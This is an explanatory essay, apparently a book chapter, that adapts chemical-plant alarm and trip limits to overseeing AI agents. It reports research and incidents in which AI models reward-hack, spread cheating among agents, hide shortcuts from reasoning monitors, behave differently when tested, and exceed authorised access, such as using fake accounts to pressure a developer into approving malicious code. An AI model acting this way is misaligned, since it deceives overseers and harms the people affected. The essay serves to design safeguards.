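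Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop these ideas at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems that use its tools, because general frontier models were improving so quickly. The programme would instead make the tools broader and more powerful. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists the work on specialised systems as cancelled. In a 2026 update, ARIA said it would turn the tools into open infrastructure and probably apply them first to cybersecurity and microelectronics. The programme's current director, Nora Ammann, has since published a second version of its thesis.

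### The plant's limits as nested sets

A state is a description of everything relevant about a system at one moment. If only the reactor's temperature matters, its state is a single number. Each limit separates the states inside it from those outside, so the reactor's four limits define four sets:

normal ⊂ no alarm ⊂ no trip ⊂ safe

The symbol ⊂ means that one set lies inside the next. For example, the no-alarm set contains every temperature below 136 °C.

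Real systems have many variables. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, defines the safe set as the states that satisfy every limit. The reactor is outside the safe set if its pressure is too high, even if its temperature is safe. Each limit has a function h that is positive inside the limit, zero on the boundary and negative outside. For the reactor's temperature, h could be 150 minus the temperature, which is 7 when the trip acts at 143 °C.

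Drawing the boundaries is not enough, because the system also has to stay inside them. A verifier would need to check two conditions:

- **Alarm condition:** starting from the alarm boundary, the system cannot reach the trip boundary before the responder has had time to act.
- **Trip condition:** once the trip starts, the system stays inside the safe set, both while the trip takes effect and afterwards.

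The margin formulas for the reactor are a simple way to meet these conditions.

The trip condition matters more for safety because it has to hold even if nobody responds to the alarm. That also makes it easier to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest checking the system against a range of possible behaviours. For the trip condition, this range can include an operator who ignores the alarm or makes the wrong adjustment. The proof still assumes that the trip works, so engineers would have to estimate its failure rate separately, as they do for a plant.

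*Safe-SDL* also describes a gentler way to stay inside the safe set. A controller limits how fast the system can approach a boundary, and the permitted speed falls as the remaining distance shrinks. For the reactor, the rule might be:

rate of rise ≤ 0.05 × (150 − temperature)

The temperature could then rise up to 1.5 °C per minute at 120 °C, but only 0.5 °C per minute at 140 °C. If the AI requests too much heat, the controller makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. This avoids a full stop, but it needs continuous measurements, a good model of the reaction and enough cooling power. A trip needs only a worst-case rate, so it could be a backup if the controller's model is wrong.

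The framework for guaranteed-safe AI includes a similar backup. In a self-driving car, monitors would check whether the world model's assumptions, such as those about weather or road conditions, still held. If the assumptions no longer held, a backup system would take over and enforce a smaller set of core safety rules.

#### Adding a latch

After a trip, the reactor has to stay stopped even once it has cooled, so its state must include whether it is running or stopped, as well as its temperature. "118 °C and running" is then a different state from "118 °C and stopped".

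Operation stops automatically at the trip boundary. Restarting requires the usual checks and an authorised reset. If the AI system could restart operation itself, or move the boundaries, the verifier would also have to prove something about the AI's judgement.

### A spending limit

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that can take actions by itself, to buy computing services. The company can accept a loss of up to $10,000. Its payment service prevents the agent from committing more than $200 a minute. Stopping the agent's spending takes one minute, and a human review takes 15. With no measurement error, the same calculation as for the reactor gives:

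trip = 10,000 − 200 × 1 = $9,800

alarm = 9,800 − 200 × 15 = $6,800

If the company expects the job to cost no more than $5,000, the two sets of limits line up like this:

| Set | Reactor temperature, °C | Agent's total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 to 120 | Up to $5,000 |
| No alarm | Below 136 | Below $6,800 |
| No trip | Below 143 | Below $9,800 |
| Safe | Up to 150 | Up to $10,000 |

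Both conditions hold. After the alarm, the agent can commit at most $3,000 during the review, so it cannot reach the trip before the review ends. After the trip, it can commit at most $200 more. The world model contains only the spending rate and the stopping time. It does not have to predict what the agent will buy or why, so the method works even if nobody understands how the agent decides.

But those two numbers have to be right. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) lists ways an attempt to stop an AI agent can fail. The agent may have started other processes that keep running after it stops, or it may still hold an access credential from before the company withdrew its permissions. Blocking payments at the payment service would deal with both problems better than shutting down the agent.

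Delayed records would also lower both limits. If a purchase can take up to five minutes to appear in the total, the recorded figure may be $1,000 too low, so the trip must drop to $8,800. The alarm must drop to $4,800, because several delayed purchases could appear during the review and make the total reach the trip early. An alarm at $4,800 is below the expected cost of the job, so the company would need faster records, a quicker reviewer or a slower agent.

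The spending rate has a similar effect. If the agent spends r dollars a minute and spending is recorded immediately, the trip is at 10,000 − r dollars and the alarm is at 10,000 − 16r dollars. Above $625 a minute, the alarm would have to sound before the agent had spent anything, so the company would in effect be reviewing the work before it began. The trip could still cap the loss.

Slowing the agent down after the alarm is often better. If the payment service immediately cut the rate to $50 a minute, the agent could commit only $750 during the review. The alarm could then be set at $9,050, well above the normal range. A company can often choose how fast a software agent acts, whereas plant operators have limited control over the speed of a chemical reaction.

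For purchases with a known price, it is simpler to have the payment service refuse any order that would take the total above $10,000, since this needs no allowance for stopping time. The trip is more useful for costs that keep growing after the order, such as rented computers that charge by the minute until someone turns them off. An alarm helps in either case, because a person may spot a pointless series of purchases before the money runs out.

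Resetting this trip also differs from resetting the reactor's, because a reactor cools down but the agent's spending is not reversed. If the reset returns the counter to zero, five trips could cost $50,000. Whoever authorises a reset should therefore have the authority to approve another possible loss of $10,000.

The limit counts every dollar spent as lost, which is cautious because some of the purchases will be useful. It may still miss losses beyond the amount spent. A $100 order could commit the company to a contract with a $20,000 cancellation fee, but only the $100 would be added to the total. To cover this risk, the company would have to count the largest possible liability or forbid such contracts.

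### Deleting the only copy of a database

Suppose the agent also maintains the only copy of a database. If it runs a deletion command, the company loses the whole database at once. The system goes straight from a normal state to an unsafe one, with no state in between where an alarm or trip could act, so even a reviewer who could respond within a second would be too late.

The specification must therefore control the action itself. The agent may not run the command unless an authorised person has approved that particular deletion, and the database must enforce this rule because the agent might misunderstand or ignore an instruction. *Safe-SDL* has a similar procedure for physical steps in a laboratory. The system records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the step and tests the result against the safety limits before carrying out the step. It then confirms what happened. In the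 database example, a simulation would reveal the danger only if the world model included the absence of any other copy.

An approval also depends on the person who gives it. Carlucci and colleagues warn that people who review an AI agent's code alongside its explanation may just confirm what the agent says it intended. This concern is plausible, but it comes from their analysis of how such reviews work and they did not measure it. A reviewer could guard against it by checking whether another copy of the database exists before reading the agent's reasons for deleting this one.

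Approving every action in advance would be impractical. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 250 hours a day. Companies would have to reserve prior approval for actions that are both harmful and hard to reverse, which means identifying those actions beforehand.

It may be better to change the system so that there is an intermediate state between deletion and permanent loss. If the storage service keeps deleted databases for 30 days, an alarm when one is deleted leaves time for a 15-minute review. The agent must not be able to shorten that period or permanently erase the stored copy. A separate backup would also help, as long as the agent cannot delete both copies.

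### What the scheme needs

Nested limits work for the spending agent and fail for the deletion because of differences in four requirements:

1. **A measurable variable.** Something has to change before the harm occurs, and the system must measure it reliably. The spending total does this. The existence of the database is easy to measure but changes only when the harm is done. For harmful advice, there may be no suitable measurement at all.
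2. **A known harmful value.** Every inner limit depends on it. The company can choose $10,000 because it knows what it can afford to lose, whereas Givaudan's factory did not know when its sugar would decompose.
3. **A bounded rate of change.** The designer needs a maximum rate to convert response time into distance. If one action can cross the whole distance, someone or something has to check it in advance.
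4. **An effective response.** It must work in the time available and leave the system in a safe state. Shutting down an agent doesn't help if its orders continue, and stopping some tasks halfway could cause damage of its own.

A developer can sometimes create a missing requirement, for example by capping the agent's spending rate or delaying permanent deletion. This is much harder for harmful advice, because there is no agreed scale on which to set a limit.

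### Partial versions that already exist

Several proposals and systems from 2026 contain parts of this scheme. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies to develop templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. One template is for an "envelope-constrained" claim that a system is safe within tested limits and, if it leaves them, will move to a safe state by halting, doing less or handing control to a person.

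This is close to the trip condition, but a developer would still have to show that the system can reach the safe state in time. The template has no separate alarm to give people a chance to act before the trip. The claim also needs monitoring, because otherwise nobody will know when the system has left its tested limits. Lee and colleagues found that at most 10 per cent of the studies linked their safety claims to monitoring during operation and to governance actions.

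Carlucci and colleagues analysed the use of AI coding agents inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One hazard they identify is an AI system that works faster than people can detect and stop a problem. For any action that affects safety, they would require detection and intervention to be faster than the AI. If oversight fell behind, the company would have to slow the AI down or hold back its outputs until oversight caught up. If the gap had already caused losses, the company would have to halt the system, audit what it did, repair the harm and change the design before restarting. These conditions are stricter than those for an ordinary trip reset.

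The requirement is hard to test as written because it compares a delay with a speed. A margin connects the two:

AI's maximum rate × time to detect and intervene ≤ margin

The public documents that Carlucci and colleagues used describe human review about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. If review took 30 minutes, the spending agent would need an alarm at $3,800. But many agents work for hours at a time. If monitoring starts only when an eight-hour session ends, the agent could commit $96,000 before anyone looks, unless a trip stops it first. Monitoring after the fact can reveal patterns of bad behaviour, but it cannot be the alarm for a loss that builds up within one session.

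The most concrete example comes from a physics laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* (Rha, Chotrattanapituk and colleagues, 2026) describes QUANTA, a system in which AI agents plan and interpret measurements of unusual materials. Conventional software checks each plan against fixed limits before operating the instruments. People still have to approve high-risk actions and make any changes to the wiring.

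QUANTA separates three ranges of settings. Hard limits define the widest, and they come from the equipment, the sample or the researchers' own restrictions. Inside it is an authorised range, where the AI may try a short test that the software has checked. The narrowest is the demonstrated range, which contains only settings that have already produced acceptable data. For the material tantalum phosphide, the software allowed temperatures from 2 to 301 K, magnetic fields up to 9 tesla and a peak current of 4.3 milliamps. It also limited temperature changes to 2 K per minute and field changes to 0.01 tesla per second.

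In one test, the AI raised the alternating current to an average of 3 milliamps, with a peak of about 4.2 milliamps, just inside the hard limit. The measured resistance differed too much from the result at 1 milliamp, so the AI did not use the higher current for its main measurements, although the software's limit alone would have allowed it. The demonstrated range thus added protection based on evidence, but mainly for the quality of the data. The researchers did not establish that 3 milliamps would damage the sample.

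Unlike engineers who set a plant's alarm and trip limits, Rha and colleagues do not derive the distances between these ranges from response times. They also warn against using one experiment's limits for another sample or wiring arrangement, much as engineers have to reconsider a plant's limits when they change a catalyst.

QUANTA does have a latch, which blocks an automatic restart after a communication or software fault until someone has established which program controls the instruments. An operator's stop command also prevents later stages from starting. But switching off the current does not remove the magnetic field, which would take 15 minutes to fall from 9 tesla to zero at the fastest permitted rate. The researchers say QUANTA is not an emergency-stop system, because a software or communication failure could prevent the shutdown. To meet the trip condition for a dangerous experiment,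 the laboratory would need a separate trip with its own sensor and switch.

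## Do AI failures give warning before they cause harm?

An alarm needs a variable that changes before the harm occurs, and the hypothetical agent that deleted a database had none. How often AI failures lack such a variable depends on three questions whose answers can differ: whether capability grows smoothly, whether bad behaviour grows smoothly, and whether a single harmful act has a measurable lead-up. For example, a model's skill at breaking into computers might improve steadily for years, while its tendency to break in without permission changes during one training run. The break-in itself might take seconds or days.

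A warning also helps only if people know what to do about it. At Givaudan's factory, 18 minutes passed between the first fault and the explosion, but key employees did not know the required response, so the time was of little use.

### Does capability grow smoothly?

The best-known evidence for gradual progress is METR's measure of "time horizons". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task an AI model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

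If the trend holds, a developer can convert a distance in capability into time, much as engineers do with temperature:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(dangerous horizon ÷ measured horizon)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 160 hours, or about a month of skilled work. Going from 27 to 160 hours takes 2.6 doublings, which would give about nine months of warning.

That figure is subject to measurement error. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true horizon were 62 hours instead of 27, the warning would shrink to about five months.

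Errors also grow near the top of the scale. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test had few tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Adding harder tasks requires a lot of specialist work. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours. The level instrument at Texas City had a similar weakness, since it could not register the levels that mattered most.

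Even a steady trend can surprise people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about half that, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. Part of the difficulty is choosing which growth rate to use. In its January update, METR found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Using the fastest of these rates, as an engineer would when setting a trip limit, shortens the nine months to about seven and a half.

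The trend also describes some abilities much better than others. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of capability, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's November update added tasks that need judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of them useful.

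*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times those of OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times those of Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress. Overestimating an ability errs on the safe side, but nobody knows whether the same gap applies to a dangerous ability. That uncertainty is too large for a nine-month margin to give much assurance.

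#### Jumps that come from the scoring

Researchers used to report that language models acquired some abilities abruptly as they grew. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady improvement can look sudden. For a task with ten independent steps, each of which succeeds with probability p:

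P(whole task succeeds) = p¹⁰

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a developer scores only complete tasks, the success rate stays near zero until each step succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. Testing the steps separately also shows the earlier improvement, which is a good reason to do so. The intermediate warning levels proposed for biological weapons would involve roughly this kind of testing.

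But harm can still increase suddenly under Schaeffer's argument. An attacker who needs all ten steps gains little from a model that usually fails at one of them, but a fairly small further improvement then helps the attacker a great deal. Developers get warning from the smooth variable only if they have identified the steps correctly. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.2 but doubted that its biological tests would catch a step change in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

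Measurements can also lag behind growth, even when it is smooth. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, 16 weeks later, which is about one doubling at the current rate. Anthropic may have known more at the time, but an outside regulator relying on the review would have used up more than a third of a nine-month margin before learning that the models might have crossed the threshold.

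### Does bad behaviour grow smoothly?

Some bad behaviour has appeared in mild forms first. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) summarises a METR pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering February and March 2026. METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers or users intended. The agents cheated in 16 per cent of their successes on hard tasks. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without the company's permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. The study excluded subtler ways of undermining human control.

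This resembles the zone between a plant's alarm and its trip, where the problem is visible and its worst form is not yet possible. Repetition helps too. In artificial scenarios, the companies' monitors caught more than 80 per cent of bad behaviour. If a monitor misses each instance with probability 0.2, and the misses are independent, then:

P(all n instances missed) = 0.2ⁿ

A monitor that misses a single act one time in five would miss all of five instances only about three times in 10,000, if the misses were independent. They may not be, because a method that hides one instance from a monitor will often hide the next.

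Mild failures warn of severe ones only if both have the same cause and somebody looks for it. The heater tubes at Martinez overheated eight days before one burst, but the staff blamed the high temperature readings on the sensors.

#### Evidence of sudden change

In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained AI agents on rewards that did not quite match the researchers' real goals. In one simulation of cars joining a motorway, the goal was to shorten journeys, but the agent was rewarded for average speed. A larger model learned to hold cars back on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic fast but made the waiting cars' journeys much longer. In several of the simulations, agents' behaviour changed qualitatively once they passed a certain level of capability. Their reward kept rising while the outcome became sharply worse. The researchers called these shifts phase transitions,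 after abrupt physical changes such as freezing.

Narrow training can also have broad effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost none. They trained another version to write flawed code only when a trigger phrase was present. Its other bad behaviour also appeared only with that phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have seen normal behaviour.

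In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread from reward hacking, in which a model passes a check by exploiting a flaw in it. They tested a model repeatedly during training. When successful hacks exceeded about 2 per cent at each training step, the model's scores worsened together on all the misalignment tests, including those for deceptive answers and sabotage of a coding project.

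That change was abrupt, but it came with a measurable rise in hacking. A developer could count successful hacks on tasks with known flaws and pause training automatically if the rate reached, say, 1 per cent. A pause at that stage would delay training and cost money, but it would not expose the public to the model. The limit would be closer to a trip than an alarm, because the other misbehaviour rose along with the hacking and left little time for discussion. It would miss any hack that the developer's detector could not recognise.

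### How fast does cheating spread among agents?

A model's behaviour can also change after training, when it sees what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it submitted work. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Vaid instructed agents not to write code to get around a test, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

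The table shows results for the model that Vaid used most, GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from several experiments with slightly different set-ups.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

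In teams that began with an empty record, with no planted example of cheating, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

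The effect differed greatly between models. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A developer therefore can't assume that a rate of spread measured in one model applies to another.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without acceptance labels. He planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in every network. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across all the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

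#### The warning time that spread leaves

In a small team, seeing a cheat accepted raises agents' cheating rate from 4 to 94 per cent. An alarm on the share of agents cheating would be nearly useless, because that share may jump from normal to extreme in one round. The alarm would have to sound at the first accepted cheat.

The larger networks leave a little more time. A rise from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds averages about 40 per cent growth per round. At that rate, if an alarm sounded when 15 per cent of agents were cheating, the company would have about one and a half rounds to act before the share reached 25 per cent. That is about 15 minutes if a round takes ten minutes, or 90 seconds if a round takes one minute.

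The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which about 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs. A flaw in the automatic grader let one agent pass off false proofs as real, and the platform added every accepted proof to a library that the other agents used. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems before the exploit appeared, and the grader then accepted proofs of the remaining 34 within 27 minutes.

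A reviewer who needed 15 minutes could have stopped the exploit if the alarm had sounded at the first false proof. If it had sounded only after half of the 34 problems had false proofs, the reviewer would have finished too late, assuming the false proofs came at a steady rate. About 24 per cent of the agents objected by auditing proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the exploit.

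Vaid's results suggest that such objections help most before the system accepts a cheat. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. He recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before acceptance. A trip could also freeze the shared record after, say, two independent warnings until a person had checked it. False warnings would sometimes stop useful work, just as a faulty sensor can stop a plant.

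Cheating probably spread faster in these experiments than it usually would. All of them used programming problems with one faulty test, and most began with a planted cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, so the spread depends on the task as well as on the other agents. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is still unclear how strongly cheating spreads in real incidents. In one incident, agents were unlikely to find the message board that promoted cheating unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

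### Does the gauge stay honest?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use that text to monitor the models. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reported that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose to hide its abilities.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as a warning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, and the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

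*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run.

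Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a sample from the start of the run, and the true number of shortcuts rose by the full 26 per cent.

| | Start of run | End of run |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

A monitor that counted admitted shortcuts would show a 10 per cent improvement, and one that searched for the usual words would show a 61 per cent improvement, even though the actual number of shortcuts would have risen by a quarter. The level reading at Texas City was misleading in the same way.

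The obvious remedy is not to penalize the reasoning, and Google presented the run as an example of why it avoids doing so. A developer who trains on a model's reasoning loses the independence that a plant gets by giving a trip its own sensor. Keeping training and monitoring apart takes care. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the exposure of reasoning to grading pressure among the problems that Anthropic's August report covers. Some models may also be able to shape their reasoning on request. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not exist yet.

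Behavioural tests have a related weakness, since a model may act differently if it recognises a test. Newer Claude models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. If test awareness explains even half of it, the scores overstate how well the newer models would behave in real use.

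In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July 2026, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than strong safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report.

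If the risk is low because a model's capability is limited, capability measurements also have to be used in place of behaviour measurements. They show how much harm the model could do, but they would not change if its behaviour worsened.

### Does a single harmful act have a lead-up?

Some harmful acts take many steps. In the AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and its usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. A monitor could have reacted to the first fake account, and the code still needed the developer's approval.

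Warning signs in the records are useful only if someone reads them in time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company did not find the fourth case, from January 2026, until August.

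It then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages and found no other case as serious. The scan suggests that such incidents are rare, but a seven-month delay is far too long for an alarm. A live check on outgoing connections would have been more useful than a better search of the transcripts, because it would have directly tested the assumption that there was no internet access, much as position indicators would have directly checked the valves at Martinez.

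Other acts, such as deleting the database or publishing a secret, take one command, so there are no intermediate steps to detect. The model's reasoning may include the plan beforehand, but a company could rely on that warning only if the reasoning were complete and something could block the command within the few seconds available.

### Which failures leave a usable margin?

The four requirements for nested limits, from a measurable variable to an effective response, sort the failures fairly well.

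| Failure | What changes before serious harm | Is there a usable margin? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overspending | Total committed | Yes, if the payment service caps the rate | Alarm and trip |
| Gradual drift in the quality of an agent's work | Error rate on repeated checks | Yes, over days or weeks | Alarm and human review |
| Growing use of computing resources | Number of running processes | Usually, if the growth rate has a limit | Alarm, then a hard cap |
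| Cheating that spreads between agents | First accepted cheat, then the share of cheaters | Often too short for people | Automatic freeze on shared work |
| Broad misbehaviour that begins in training | Rate of detected reward hacks | Perhaps, during training | Automatic pause and investigation |
| One irreversible act | Little or nothing | No | Prior approval, delay or backup |
| Concealed behaviour | The reading may stay normal | No, if the gauge is the model's own account | Outside measurements and restricted access |

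Drift is the AI failure most like corrosion. Suppose an agent that processes invoices has an error rate of 2 per cent, which rises by one percentage point a week. If the company can tolerate 10 per cent, an alarm at 5 per cent leaves five weeks before that limit. But the company has to check enough invoices to measure the rate accurately. With 100 checks a week, a true rate of 5 per cent would usually produce readings from about 1 to 9 per cent. With 1,000, the range would be about 3.6 to 6.4 per cent.

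Resource use may grow exponentially, so the margin between the alarm and the limit should be set as a ratio. If an agent's processes double every ten minutes and the platform can handle 1,000, an alarm at 100 processes leaves about 33 minutes before the limit is reached. An alarm at 500, halfway to the limit, leaves ten minutes.

A failure can move to the bottom of the table if the agent can conceal it. Spending has a usable margin because the payment service keeps the total, regardless of what the agent reports. If the company relied on the agent's own expense report, a normal total would be weak evidence that spending was normal. Normal results on the weekly checks for drift are also weak evidence if the agent can recognise the checks and take more care with them.

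### How plants handle hazards that give little warning

Someone defending the plant model could reply that many chemical hazards also develop too fast for an operator to respond, as in the faster version of the invented reactor, and that plants use trips and relief valves for those. Plants also reduce the amount of hazardous material they hold, which limits how much can be released, however quickly a tank fails.

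Each of these has an AI counterpart. The payment service that refuses orders over the limit works like a trip. Keeping deleted databases for 30 days resembles a relief device, because it limits the damage after other protections have failed. Limiting an AI's access, such as by giving it a prepaid account of $500 instead of $10,000 or a password that expires after an hour, is like keeping a smaller inventory.

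Unlike alarms and trips, restricting access works without a warning or an accurate gauge. An agent with $500 cannot spend $10,000, even if its reasoning is misleading. This makes restricting access the most useful of the plant's methods against concealed behaviour and failures that happen in a single step. But it also makes the agent less useful, just as a smaller tank makes a plant less flexible, so a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to raise the limits.

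Dividing access among more agents may not reduce the total risk. If a company replaces one agent that controls $10,000 with 20 that control $500 each, one faulty agent can lose only $500. But if all 20 use the same model and read the same record, a bad idea that spreads to all of them could still cost $10,000. The company would also need to cap the group's total.

The comparison with process plants is weakest where an AI system can change the protection itself. Unlike a chemical, an AI system can behave better when it is monitored, or persuade an operator to remove a safeguard. When Mythos 5 pressed a developer to approve its code, it was trying to get past a barrier that the developer controlled. The people who can raise an agent's limits therefore need a way to check its requests without relying on its explanation.
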